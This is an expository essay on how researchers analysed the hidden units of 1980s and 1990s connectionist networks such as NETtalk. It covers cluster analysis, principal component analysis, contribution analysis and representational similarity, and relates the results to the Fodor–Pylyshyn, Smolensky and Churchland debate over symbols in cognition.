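# Hidden-unit analysis of 1980s and 1990s connectionist networks and the symbol question

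## Hidden units, classical symbols and the methods of analysis

Connectionism is an approach to studying the mind that models perception, language and reasoning with artificial neural networks, collections of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* traces it to the 1940s and describes a loss of interest and funding after the 1960s, then a lasting revival in the 1980s. The revival came with a practical way to train networks that have hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Training determines what each hidden unit does, so a network may perform its task well without its builders knowing how. Researchers of the 1980s and 1990s therefore recorded the activity of hidden units in trained networks and looked for structure in it. They found groups that matched vowels and consonants or nouns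 and verbs, and patterns that resembled rules of logic.

These findings bore on a debate in cognitive science about symbols. According to the established theory, thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as a computer program operates on expressions. Connectionists proposed to do without such symbols, so finding them in a network that had not been given any would be unexpected support for the established theory. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagreed about whether this had happened, and people who now study the internal activity of large language models disagree about similar questions.

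### A three-layer network and its training

A typical network of the period has one layer each of input, hidden and output units. The experimenter presents an item by setting the activity of the input units, for instance to 1 for each feature an animal has and 0 for each it lacks. Activity then passes forward through the connections, and the experimenter reads the answer from the output units.

Every hidden and output unit performs the same small calculation. It multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias:

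net input = (weight₁ × activity₁) + (weight₂ × activity₂) + … + bias

An S-shaped function, the sigmoid, turns this sum into an activity between 0 and 1:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

Take a hidden unit with two inputs at 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Its net input is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and its activity is about 0.73. A strongly negative net input gives an activity near 0, a strongly positive one an activity near 1. (Some networks use a bell-shaped function instead, and their units go by the name of value units.)

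What the network can do depends on its weights, and there are too many of them to set by hand. Connecting each of a hundred units to each of another hundred takes 10,000 weights. *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) recounts that the learning rules of the 1960s worked only for networks without a hidden layer. Such networks cannot compute some very simple functions, the standard example being "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. To compute it, a single output unit would need a positive net input when exactly one input is active and a negative net input otherwise. Then weight₁ + bias and weight₂ + bias must both be positive, so their sum, weight₁ + weight₂ + 2 × bias, is positive. But the bias alone and weight₁ + weight₂ + bias must both be negative, which makes the same sum negative, so no weights work. Adding a hidden unit solves the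 problem if there is a way to train it.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the collection that did most to revive connectionism, published a chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with such a method. Researchers now call it back-propagation. The weights start at small random values. The experimenter presents an input, lets the network produce an output and compares it with the desired one, the target. Each output unit then gets an error signal:

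output error signal = (target − activity) × activity × (1 − activity)

The product activity × (1 − activity) is the slope of the sigmoid. It is greatest at an activity of 0.5, so that units in the middle of their range change most and units already near 0 or 1 change little. Hidden units have no target. Their error signals come from the output units, backward along the same connections:

hidden error signal = activity × (1 − activity) × sum of (output error signal × connecting weight)

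Each weight then changes by a small amount equal to the learning rate times the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activity. The cycle repeats over the whole set of examples, often hundreds or thousands of times.

Suppose the hidden unit from the example above feeds one output unit through a weight of −2, and that output unit has an activity of 0.6 and a target of 1. The output error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. The hidden error signal is 0.73 × 0.27 × (0.096 × −2), or about −0.038. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the fully active input falls from 2 to about 1.98. The hidden unit will be slightly less active next time, and since it inhibits the output unit, the output will move up toward its target. The hidden unit's weights are adjusted only to reduce errors at later units, and the calculation doesn't specify what the hidden unit should represent.

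The random starting weights also matter. If all weights began equal, hidden units with the same connections would receive the same error signal and stay identical. Small random differences prevent this, and training enlarges them until the units take on different roles that no one planned. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported that their simulations left them "surprised by the kinds of representations our learning mechanism discovers".

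Their network for exclusive or is small enough to interpret directly. It had one hidden unit and reached a solution after 558 passes through the four possible inputs. After training, the hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, although no training example labelled that condition. A connection of weight −6.4 from each input switched the unit off in the other cases. When the unit was on, its connection of weight −9.4 to the output unit kept the output off.

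Another chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's collection describes a larger analysis of the same sort, on a network trained by a different method. The network received two rows of eight binary units. The second row repeated the pattern in the first, either unmoved or shifted one place to the left or right, and the network had to learn to tell which. The researchers drew the weights of all 24 hidden units as black and white rectangles. Five units seemed to do very little. Most of the rest had become detectors for particular places. For example, one responded to the fourth unit of the first row together with the fifth unit of the second, and supported the answer "shifted right".

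Reading units one by one in this way works when each unit has a function that a person can name. It works badly for a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. The analyst then needs to compare whole patterns, so for every input one records the activity of all hidden units as a list of numbers, the activation vector. A network with fifty hidden units yields fifty numbers per input, too many to survey by eye across hundreds of inputs, so researchers usually used two statistical procedures.

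### Cluster analysis and principal component analysis

Hierarchical cluster analysis turns a set of vectors into a tree. For example, a network with only two hidden units might produce these activation vectors for four input words: *cat* (0.9, 0.1), *dog* (0.8, 0.2), *see* (0.1, 0.9) and *eat* (0.2, 0.7). The first step is to calculate the distance between every pair. With straight-line distance, *cat* and *dog* are √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 apart, because they differ by 0.1 on each unit. The full set of distances is as follows.

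| | dog | see | eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| **dog** | | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| **see** | | | 0.22 |

The smallest distance is the 0.14 between *cat* and *dog*, so the procedure merges them into a group. Under complete linkage, the distance between two groups is the largest distance between any member of one and any member of the other. The new group is therefore 1.13 from *see* (the distance from *cat*, since *dog* is nearer) and 0.92 from *eat*. The smallest distance is now the 0.22 between *see* and *eat*, so these two merge next. The procedure then joins the two remaining groups at a height of 1.13, the distance between *cat* and *see*.

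The resulting tree has two branches, one with *cat* and *dog*, the other with *see* and *eat*. The words within each branch join low, at 0.14 and 0.22, and the two branches join high, at 1.13, which indicates tight groups far apart. An analyst would probably label the branches "nouns" and "verbs", but "animals" and "actions" would fit equally well. Either pair of labels would come from the analyst, because the procedure received only eight numbers and no grammatical information.

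The procedure also returns a tree for any data. Four points on a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3 are almost evenly spaced, and few people would see groups in them. Complete linkage still joins 2.1 and 3 at a distance of 0.9, then 0 and 1 at 1, then the two pairs at 3, which gives a tree of the same form as the one for the four words. Branches alone are therefore no evidence of categories. Evidence has to come from the heights of the joins, agreement with a classification fixed beforehand, or comparison with an untrained network. The choice of linkage also matters, since using the smallest or average distance between groups can produce a different tree from the same vectors.

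Principal component analysis treats the vectors as points in space and finds the directions along which they vary most. It subtracts the average vector, finds the line through the centre along which the points spread out furthest, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. For the four words, the average is (0.5, 0.475), and the first line runs roughly from high activity on unit one and low activity on unit two to the reverse. Positions along it are about 0.55 for *cat*, 0.41 for *dog*, −0.37 for *eat* and −0.58 for *see*, and it accounts for over 99 per cent of the variance. With fifty hidden units, the analyst can plot the vectors along two or three such directions and see much of their arrangement. Unlike a tree, the plot preserves direction, so it can show whether the same difference between inputs produces the same displacement in several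 places. But variance does not measure how much the network's output depends on a direction, so one with little variance may still matter a good deal.

### Symbols with parts

In their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known statement of the theory that connectionists set out to challenge. They treated the study of computers as an experimental science, and their hypothesis concerned physical symbol systems. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, combines them into expressions, and has processes that make new expressions from old ones. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", in the wording that Asaro (1994) quotes. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general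 intelligence would prove, upon analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a sharper account of what one would have to find. They defined a classical architecture by two claims. First, its representations have a combinatorial structure, in which complex representations contain simpler ones as parts and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that structure, so a single operation can take any expression of the form "P and Q" and return P, however long P may be. They meant both claims literally. The relation between a symbol and the expression that contains it must correspond to a physical relation in the brain or machine, and this physical structure must cause the behaviour.

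Their simplest illustration compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P, which it can do because the first expression contains the second. The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A and B" that excites a node labeled "A". The first label is complex, but its node has no parts that mean anything, and the machine would run identically if someone swapped or erased all the labels. This warning applies fully to hidden-unit analysis, since an analyst who writes "noun" beside a cluster is also adding a label.

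Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that distributed representations do not escape the objection, even though a pattern over many units has parts. They held that a constituent must itself be a representation and must be present whenever the whole is present, whereas a group of units that helps to realise a pattern need not represent anything. Units that stand for small features do not meet this requirement either. If the pattern for *cup* includes a unit for "has a handle", the feature belongs to the definition of a cup, but it is not part of the representation in the way that the word "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

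Features that mark roles don't record who does what when two thoughts are combined. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary is the set "John as agent, loves, Mary as patient". Adding the thought that Bill hates Sally gives a set with two agents, two patients and two verbs, which is also the set for the thought that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. Separate features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would fix this, but the number of basic features would then grow to roughly the number of sentences in the language.

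Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument rests on what they called the systematicity of thought. No speaker of a language can understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A traveller with a phrase book might, because one can memorise any entry without the others. The same holds for thoughts, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that it holds for animals too. One would not expect to find an animal that can learn to pick a picture of a square above a triangle but can never learn to pick the reverse. If both thoughts consist of the same parts combined by the same rules, it follows that a creature capable of one is capable of the other. If each thought is instead a node or a pattern without constituents, a network could have one and lack the other, or could simplify conjunctions of three and five statements but not of four.

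Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a network that happens to handle both arrangements, but they objected that connectionism does not explain why every mind should handle both. A modeller who stipulates that all networks have both capacities must still supply a mechanism that enforces the stipulation, and the only one they knew of was classical. They required a theory to make systematicity unavoidable, not just possible. A network that generalises correctly to new arrangements after training would show that systematicity is possible. Whether it also meets the stronger requirement depends on why it generalises, which cannot be determined from its outputs alone.

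They did not object to networks as such. Neurons must somehow carry out symbolic processes, they argued, and a connectionist model might explain how. Such a model, later called a mere implementation, would describe the machinery underlying a classical theory without adding any psychology. The paper ends with four options for connectionists: keep unstructured representations, accept structured ones but process them by association, settle for implementation, or confine networks to statistical inference tasks. Later discussion reduced these to the dilemma restated in *Systematicity redux*. A network without constituent structure cannot explain the systematicity of thought, while one that explains it because it has such structure implements the classical theory rather than offering an alternative. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen models proposed as ways out of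 the dilemma.

### Subsymbols

The most developed rival view appeared in the same year, in Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Smolensky observed that symbols in the traditional theory both refer to things, usually the same things as ordinary words, and serve as the objects on which the program operates. His kind of network separates these two roles. Calculations operate on the activities of single units, which he named subsymbols, and a single unit has no meaning that an ordinary word would capture. A concept such as *coffee*, which the traditional theory represents with one symbol, corresponds to a complex pattern over a large number of units, each of which also takes part in many other patterns.

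Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses gave him an example. At the level of conscious concepts, the task concerns words such as "go" and "went". The model represents "go" as a pattern over a very large number of fine phonetic features, such as roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness.

Smolensky accepted that such a network could be described with symbols and rules, but he held that for intuitive skills, as distinct from the conscious following of instructions, the description would always be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Exact laws, in his view, exist only at the level of the units. He compared symbolic descriptions to classical mechanics, which works as an approximation for reasons that quantum mechanics explains. This was his answer to the charge that networks merely implement symbolic programs. A computer follows its program exactly, so the program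 is a complete account of what the machine does at that level. If no symbolic program fits the network exactly, the network does not implement one. He wrote that it would be a genuine defeat for the research programme if valid networks turned out to be implementations of exact symbolic programs.

The two sides differed most concretely over whether a part stays the same from one whole to another. Smolensky expected it to vary. Subtracting the pattern for "can without coffee" from that for "can with coffee" should leave a different result from the same subtraction with a tree or a man in place of the can, though the several versions of *coffee* would share a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that some inferences require a part to keep the same meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only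 if "slower than" means the same each time, and they saw no account of mere similarity that would guarantee that the inference is valid. Their reply is strong for strict logic but weaker as a claim about how people actually reason. Smolensky conceded that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

These arguments did not require anyone to look inside a network, but doing so promised evidence that argument could not supply. In many models of the time, including the past-tense model, the designers had built features from linguistics into the input and output units, so finding those features there would show nothing about what the network had learned. Hidden units, however, were shaped only by the task and the training procedure. Smolensky named their analysis as one way to discover what subsymbols represent, and on the classical side Newell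 and Simon had already made their hypothesis depend on what analysis would reveal. The opposing views implied different results. If the same parts recurred unchanged in every arrangement, and the network's further processing depended on them, that would favour Fodor and Pylyshyn and make the network an implementation of a classical system. Patterns that shifted with context and matched words or rules only approximately would favour Smolensky. Since experimenters could record every activity and weight in a network, which no one could do with a brain, it seemed reasonable to expect that analysis would settle the question.

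## Clusters of speech sounds in NETtalk

NETtalk, which converts written English into speech sounds, was one of the most complex networks of its time, and its hidden units soon became a standard example in the debate about symbols. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, chose the task because English spelling mixes regular patterns with exceptions. The letter *a* is long in *brave*, *gave* and almost every other word ending in *-ave*, but not in *have*. Commercial speech programs applied pronunciation rules and kept a separate dictionary of exceptions. NETtalk instead uses one set of weights, adjusted by back-propagation, for both regular and irregular words. Evidence that the trained network treats vowels as a category, or follows anything like a rule, therefore has to come from its hidden units.

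### From letters to sounds

The text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network has to produce the sound of the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one is active at a time. The resulting 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. There are 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections, and one threshold for each of the 309 units brings the total to the 18,629 weights that the paper reports.

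The outputs represent phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. Twenty-one output units stand for features such as the place in the mouth where a sound is made, whether the vocal cords vibrate, and how high the tongue is in a vowel. The other five encode stress and syllable boundaries. The *b* of *bet* switches on the units for "voiced", "labial" and "stop", and the *p* of *pet* switches on only "labial" and "stop". Since the network's output rarely matches any phoneme's code exactly, Sejnowski and Rosenberg took its answer to be the phoneme whose code made the smallest angle with the output vector.

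Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network on two bodies of text. The first was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. After 50 passes through it, the network produced 95 per cent of the phonemes correctly. It scored 78 per cent on the speaker's next 439 words, which were not in the training text. The second was the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary, which are also among the most irregular. On these words, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent, and one with none, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs, reached 82 per cent. Most of the task therefore needs no hidden units. They allow the network to respond to combinations of inputs, in this case letters, as they do in the network for exclusive or.

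Without further training, the network with 120 hidden units got 77 per cent of the phonemes right in the whole dictionary of 20,012 words, and after five passes through the dictionary it got 90 per cent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight did little harm to performance, and estimated from this that four bits are enough to specify a weight. The standard network with 80 hidden units therefore holds about 80,000 bits, too few to store the dictionary as a list, which takes up nearly 2,000,000 bits with its stress marks. NETtalk must have compressed some of the dictionary's regularities, but this alone does not prove that it learned rules, because words with similar spellings can share weights without any rule that covers them.

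The first hint of the network's categories came from the order in which it learned them. Early in training, it distinguished vowels from consonants but used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so its output sounded like babbling when played through a speech synthesiser. Once well trained, it rarely confused the two classes, and its typical mistakes were between similar sounds, such as the *th* of *thesis* and the *th* of *these*.

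### One tree from three networks

For any given letter, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were nearly inactive. A few units had an identifiable function, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore analyzed patterns of activity across all the hidden units. For each pairing of a letter with a phoneme in the training words, such as *c* with the sound of *k*, they averaged each unit's activity over every occurrence of that pairing. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each, which they grouped by hierarchical cluster analysis with Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

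The tree divided first into vowels and consonants, with no exceptions. The vowels then divided by letter, so that all the pronunciations of *a* formed one group, those of *e* another, and so on. The consonants grouped more by sound. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), the philosopher Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski, one of NETtalk's builders, report that the patterns for *p* and *b* lay very close together, as did those for all the letter-sound pairings that produce a hard *c*.

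Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could find no units with the same function in different networks. The trees still showed the same hierarchy, though some details differed. Churchland and Sejnowski add that vowels were grouped by letter in every network they examined, while the arrangement of consonants varied more. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units rather than to single units, and suggested that the same might be true of neurons in the cerebral cortex.

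The three runs show that the tree was not an accident of the starting weights. How much of it was learned remains unclear, because all three networks were trained on the same inputs and targets, and both already contained some of the structure. In the output code printed in the paper's appendix, ordinary vowels switch on a unit for high, medium or low tongue position and ordinary consonants do not, so the targets effectively marked which sounds were vowels. Hidden patterns that have to activate the same output units through the same weights tend to become alike.

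The grouping of vowels by letter may need even less explanation. Two pairings that involve the same letter always activate the same input unit in the middle of the window, while the effects of the surrounding letters vary from word to word and partly average out. Random weights alone would probably give the *a* of *bat* and the *a* of *bake* similar average patterns. A comparison with an untrained network would have shown how much of the tree exists before learning, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report one.

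### Ten vowels and their spelling

In a separate analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) removed one of these difficulties by training a version of the network in which each of the 55 output units stood for a single phoneme or special symbol. In this one-of-many code, no two sounds share an active output unit, so the targets don't indicate which sounds are vowels or which are alike. After ten passes through 16,000 words, the network produced 92 per cent of the phonemes and 56 per cent of whole words correctly. On 1,000 new words, it produced 90 per cent of the phonemes and 49 per cent of whole words correctly.

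Rosenberg used the new words for his analysis. He averaged the hidden activity for each of 48 phonemes, whatever letter spelled them, and left out the cases the network got wrong. He defined the distance between two phonemes as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their average vectors, and merged groups according to the average distance between their members. Vowels and consonants separated again, except for two vowel-like sounds that grouped with the consonants. The division therefore does not depend on an output code with vowel features, but it could still depend heavily on the input, since vowels are spelled with a small set of letters and usually have consonants on either side.

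Among the vowels, the tree first separated those made with the tongue toward the front of the mouth, as in *Pete*, *bit*, *bet* and *bat*, from those made toward the back, as in *lute*, *book* and *boat*. It then divided each group by tongue height. The vowels appeared to be arranged by articulation, even though no articulatory features had been built into this network.

To test the impression, Rosenberg used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis in which the analyst rotates the main directions to make them easier to interpret. He analysed ten simple vowels, leaving out diphthongs, such as the vowel of *bite*, in which the tongue moves. Three factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variance. He named them "lowness", "backness" and "frontness" after the vowels that scored highest on each, although the weak vowel at the start of *about*, which phoneticians class as central,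 also scored high on frontness. He then used linear regression to predict each vowel's textbook values for place of articulation and height from its three factor scores. The predicted and textbook values had a correlation of 0.96 for both place and height.

That is less remarkable than it looks, because a regression with three weights and a constant can fit ten points fairly well even with meaningless predictors. Once the average is removed, ten values can vary in nine independent directions. Three predictors cover three of those directions, and an unrelated set of target values will on average have three ninths of its variance there. In general, for *k* unrelated predictors and *n* points,

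expected squared correlation = k / (n − 1)

With ten vowels, the squared correlation expected by chance is 0.33 for three predictors and 0.44 for four, equivalent to correlations of about 0.58 and 0.67. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the correlation has to reach about 0.84 with three predictors and 0.90 with four. Rosenberg's 0.96 is well above both thresholds, so the hidden patterns did carry information about the articulation of vowels.

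Rosenberg then investigated where the information came from. He first applied the same procedure to the network's errors, reasoning that vowels with similar hidden patterns should be confused more often. The errors showed a similar trend, but the four-factor fits of 0.87 and 0.85 just missed significance. Next, without using the network, he counted how often each of the ten vowels is spelled with each letter in the dictionary. The vowel of *bat* is written with *a* 99.9 per cent of the time and that of *bet* with *e* 93.6 per cent. The vowel of *lute* is written with *o* 46 per cent of the time and *u* 50 per cent, and the vowel of *book* is divided equally between the same two letters. He found that vowels articulated close together in the mouth tend to have similar spellings. Four factors drawn from these percentages predicted place of articulation with a correlation of 0.95 and height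 with one of 0.79.

| Source of the factors | Number of factors | Fit to place | Fit to height | Fit expected by chance | Fit needed for 5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Network's errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Spelling frequencies | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For place of articulation, a table of letter frequencies does almost as well as the hidden layer. (Rosenberg printed a significance level below 0.001 for the spelling fit, but his F value corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant.) The network may have arranged its vowels from front to back simply because it encoded which letters spell them.

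The spelling factors' fit to height, 0.79 with four predictors, is not significantly better than chance. After the standard correction for the number of predictors, the spelling factors account for about 32 per cent of the variance in height and the hidden units for about 88 per cent, compared with 84 and 89 per cent for place. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height requires information from several letters at once, which the hidden units had and his one-letter counts did not. He proposed testing this with networks that see only one letter at a time, which should predict height especially poorly. If he was right, height is the best candidate in NETtalk for structure that the hidden layer added to what single letters supply, though ten vowels are a small sample for that conclusion.

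### Why the two trees disagree

The two 1987 papers agree on the main division but contradict each other on almost all the groupings within it. In the joint paper, vowels group by letter and consonants more by sound, whereas in Rosenberg's paper, vowels group by articulation and consonants by letter. For example, one of his consonant groups contained the *t* of *test*, the *ch* of *chin*, the *sh* of *shin* and both *th* sounds, all of which the letter *t* can spell. Rosenberg mentions the other analysis but not the disagreement.

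For the vowels, the choice of averages could explain why one paper found grouping by letter and the other found grouping by articulation. A vector for "*a* as in *bat*" belongs to one letter, so whole branches of the joint paper's tree can correspond to letters. A vector for the weak vowel of *about* mixes all the letters that spell it, roughly 25 per cent *a*, 15 per cent *e*, 21 per cent *i*, 26 per cent *o* and 14 per cent *u*, so a branch made of such vectors cannot correspond to a single letter. Letters still influence these mixed averages. If a network's hidden units registered only the middle letter and nothing about its sound, the vowels of *lute* and *book* would get nearly identical averages because their mixtures of *o* and *u* are nearly identical, and an analyst would find two back vowels side by side. The two groupings may therefore come from the same pattern in the hidden units,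 averaged in two ways.

Averaging also affects how the consonants cluster. The joint paper has separate vectors for the *c* of *cat* and the *k* of *Ken*. Because both require the same output, they can join low in the tree, which counts as evidence of grouping by sound. Rosenberg's procedure combined them into one vector for the phoneme before clustering, so his tree could only show which *different* phonemes were alike, and these often shared a letter.

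This doesn't account for *p* and *b*, which differ in both letter and phoneme but lay close together in the joint analysis. The output code is the more likely cause. The original network had to turn on the "labial" and "stop" units for both sounds, so training made their hidden patterns more similar. In Rosenberg's network each sound had its own output unit, so the targets didn't favour grouping them.

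Some evidence for this explanation comes from a later network that combined the joint paper's averages with Rosenberg's type of output. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria clustered 65 letter-to-sound averages from a descendant of NETtalk that had 300 hidden units and a separate output unit for each phoneme. Some branches were grouped by letter and others by sound. For example, pronunciations of *i* and *y* clustered together when they sounded alike. So grouping by sound can appear without shared output features, provided the averages are taken separately for each letter. But Bullinaria's network also had a wider window and a vocabulary of one-syllable words, and the two networks of 1987 differed in training words and distance measure as well as in their averages and outputs. To separate the causes, one would have to train networks with each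 output code on the same words and cluster each network using both kinds of average.

For now, statements such as "NETtalk represents consonants by their sound" are incomplete unless they include the method of analysis, because changing the method preserves the division between vowels and consonants but not the finer groups.

### Activity and its effect on the output

The results were worse when Bullinaria clustered individual words instead of averages. The network pronounced all of its 2,998 training words correctly, including irregular ones. A tree of 72 words containing the letter *i* seemed to separate the long vowel of *tide* from the short vowel of *pick*, but some words were in the wrong group. *Give*, which has a short vowel, was in the long group next to *gibe*, and *pint*, which has a long one, was in the short group next to *tint*. All the words ending in *-ind* that rhyme with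 *mind* were also misplaced. Someone who had only the tree would have concluded that the network had learned the rule that a final *e* lengthens the vowel, but not the exceptions. The distances were also so similar, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that Bullinaria doubted whether clustering made much sense.

This is because the network itself makes no use of Euclidean distance, as Bullinaria (1994) pointed out in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*. Its output units respond only to weighted sums of hidden-unit activity. Large differences in the activity of a hidden unit with output weights near zero therefore change the tree but not the pronunciation, while a small difference in the activity of a unit with a large output weight can change *gibe* into *give*.

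Churchland and Sejnowski drew a related lesson from a second network, trained to work out the curvature of surfaces from shading. Its hidden units responded best to bars and edges, much like cells in the visual cortex that many neuroscientists thought detected object boundaries, but the units had nothing to do with boundaries. Churchland and Sejnowski argued that one can tell what a unit is for only by also examining the units it acts on.

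In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed a measure that does this, and he tried it on a small version of NETtalk. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe the method, which Sanger called contribution analysis. For each input, each hidden unit and each output unit, one calculates

contribution = hidden activity × output weight × sign of the target

where the sign is +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output toward the correct answer and a negative one pushes it away. Suppose an output unit should be off. A hidden unit with an activity of 0.9 and an output weight of 0.1 contributes −0.09, a slight push in the wrong direction. Another with an activity of only 0.3 and a weight of −4 contributes +1.2. An analysis of activity alone would rank the first unit above the second, though the second has over ten times the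 effect.

Each input to the standard NETtalk produces 80 × 26 = 2,080 contributions, so Sanger still needed statistics to summarise them. He applied principal component analysis to one slice of the data at a time. A slice for one output unit shows how control of that unit is distributed across the hidden units, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it affects.

The measure is well founded for a network with one hidden layer, because the contributions to an output unit, without the sign, add up with its bias to exactly the net input that determines its activity. The sign is more questionable, because it comes from the target, which the network does not receive when it runs. Shultz and Elman found this problem in networks trained to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. With the sign included, the contributions were alike for points on opposite sides of the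 centre, which always lie on different spirals, so they concealed the distinction the networks had learned to make. Shultz and Elman suggested that analysts might do better without the sign. Contributions also show how strongly a hidden unit acts on the output but not what in the input it responds to, so they supplement the analysis of activity and cannot replace it.

For networks with one output unit per phoneme, Bullinaria used a simpler version of the same idea, plotting each word by the net input it gave to the output units for long and short *i*. The irregular words fell on the correct side, often close to the border. When he shrank all the weights by a constant factor to imitate brain damage, the words near the border tended to cross it first, and the errors were mostly irregular words pronounced as if they were regular. Unlike the cluster tree, the plot could be used to predict how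 the network would fail.

He also tested a statistical method that searches for the direction in hidden-unit space that best separates two chosen groups. With 160 words and 300 hidden units, it separated the groups perfectly, even when he assigned words to them at random. With a much larger set of words, the direction it found for the two sounds of *i* was 113 degrees from the one the output weights used. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angle was 24 degrees. The more spare units a network has, the more easily an analyst can find a distinction in its activity that doesn't affect its output.

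### Clusters as concepts

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the clusters their most ambitious interpretation. McCauley's review *Brainwork* identifies a "prototype activation model" of neural representation as the basis of many of Churchland's positions on mind and science. In this model, each activation vector is a point in a space whose axes are the hidden units. Training divides the space into regions, each with a prototype at its centre, and the network applies a concept to something by producing a point near that concept's prototype. NETtalk's tree would then be a small system of concepts, with "vowel" as a large region and the pronunciations of *a* as a smaller region inside it. A concept gets its content from its position relative to the others, and the account does not use symbols or sentences.

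Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski likewise presented NETtalk as a demonstration that a network can perform a very complex task "without symbols and without rules to manipulate symbols". That is true of how the network was built and trained. But the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn was about whether an accurate description of the *trained* network would include symbols, and a cluster tree doesn't settle that. The philosopher Andy Clark later discussed NETtalk in connection with this dispute.

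Fodor and fellow philosopher Ernie Lepore attacked Paul Churchland's account in an exchange that began in 1992. If a concept is a position in a space, two people have the same concept only if their positions match, which requires their axes to match. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match axes across their three networks because they could not pair the units of one with those of another, so it would be meaningless to ask whether the coordinates of "vowel" agreed. One could try to match axes by what they stand for, but the theory was supposed to explain what things stand for. Requiring concepts to be only similar does not help, because similar positions also need common axes. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) maintained that nobody had any idea how to construct the required notion of similarity, for much the same reasons that nobody could construct a clear notion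 of sameness.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, had by then proposed comparing networks by the distances between representations, which avoids having to match their axes. The method measures the distance between every pair of items in each network and checks whether pairs that are close in one are also close in the other. In the earlier example, the activation vectors were (0.9, 0.1) for *cat*, (0.8, 0.2) for *dog*, (0.1, 0.9) for *see* and (0.2, 0.7) for *eat*. A second network with three hidden units might represent the same words as (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.2). The two networks have different numbers of axes and share no coordinate for *cat*, but all six distances are identical, from 0.14 between *cat* and *dog* to 1.13 between *cat* and *see*.

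Laakso and Cottrell applied their measure to networks trained by back-propagation on a single categorisation task. The networks encoded the inputs differently and had different numbers of hidden units, but their hidden layers reached similar arrangements. This quantified the similarity Sejnowski and Rosenberg had seen when they compared three trees, and extended the result to networks of different sizes. Townsend (2023) developed the method further to test Churchland's theory and several rivals. Researchers still disagree about the best measure, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing ones.

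The method refutes the claim that spaces with different axes cannot be compared, but the analyst must use the inputs to match items in one network with items in the other. The distances alone do not show that a cluster concerns speech sounds. Churchland published his own answer in 1998. Fodor and Lepore dismissed it as beside the point, and also argued that a working measure of similarity would not give a theory of meaning what it needs. Things are always similar in some respect, they wrote, and it can matter which. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble one without, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone there. Similarly, being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a comatose Nixon.

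*Give* and *gibe* are an example of this inside a network. Their patterns are close in Euclidean distance, but the output weights respond to how they differ. Churchland's theory could accommodate this by measuring distance along the directions that affect the output, as Bullinaria did for single phonemes. The similarity of two concepts would then depend on how the network uses them, so two networks with the same clusters but different tasks might have different concepts.

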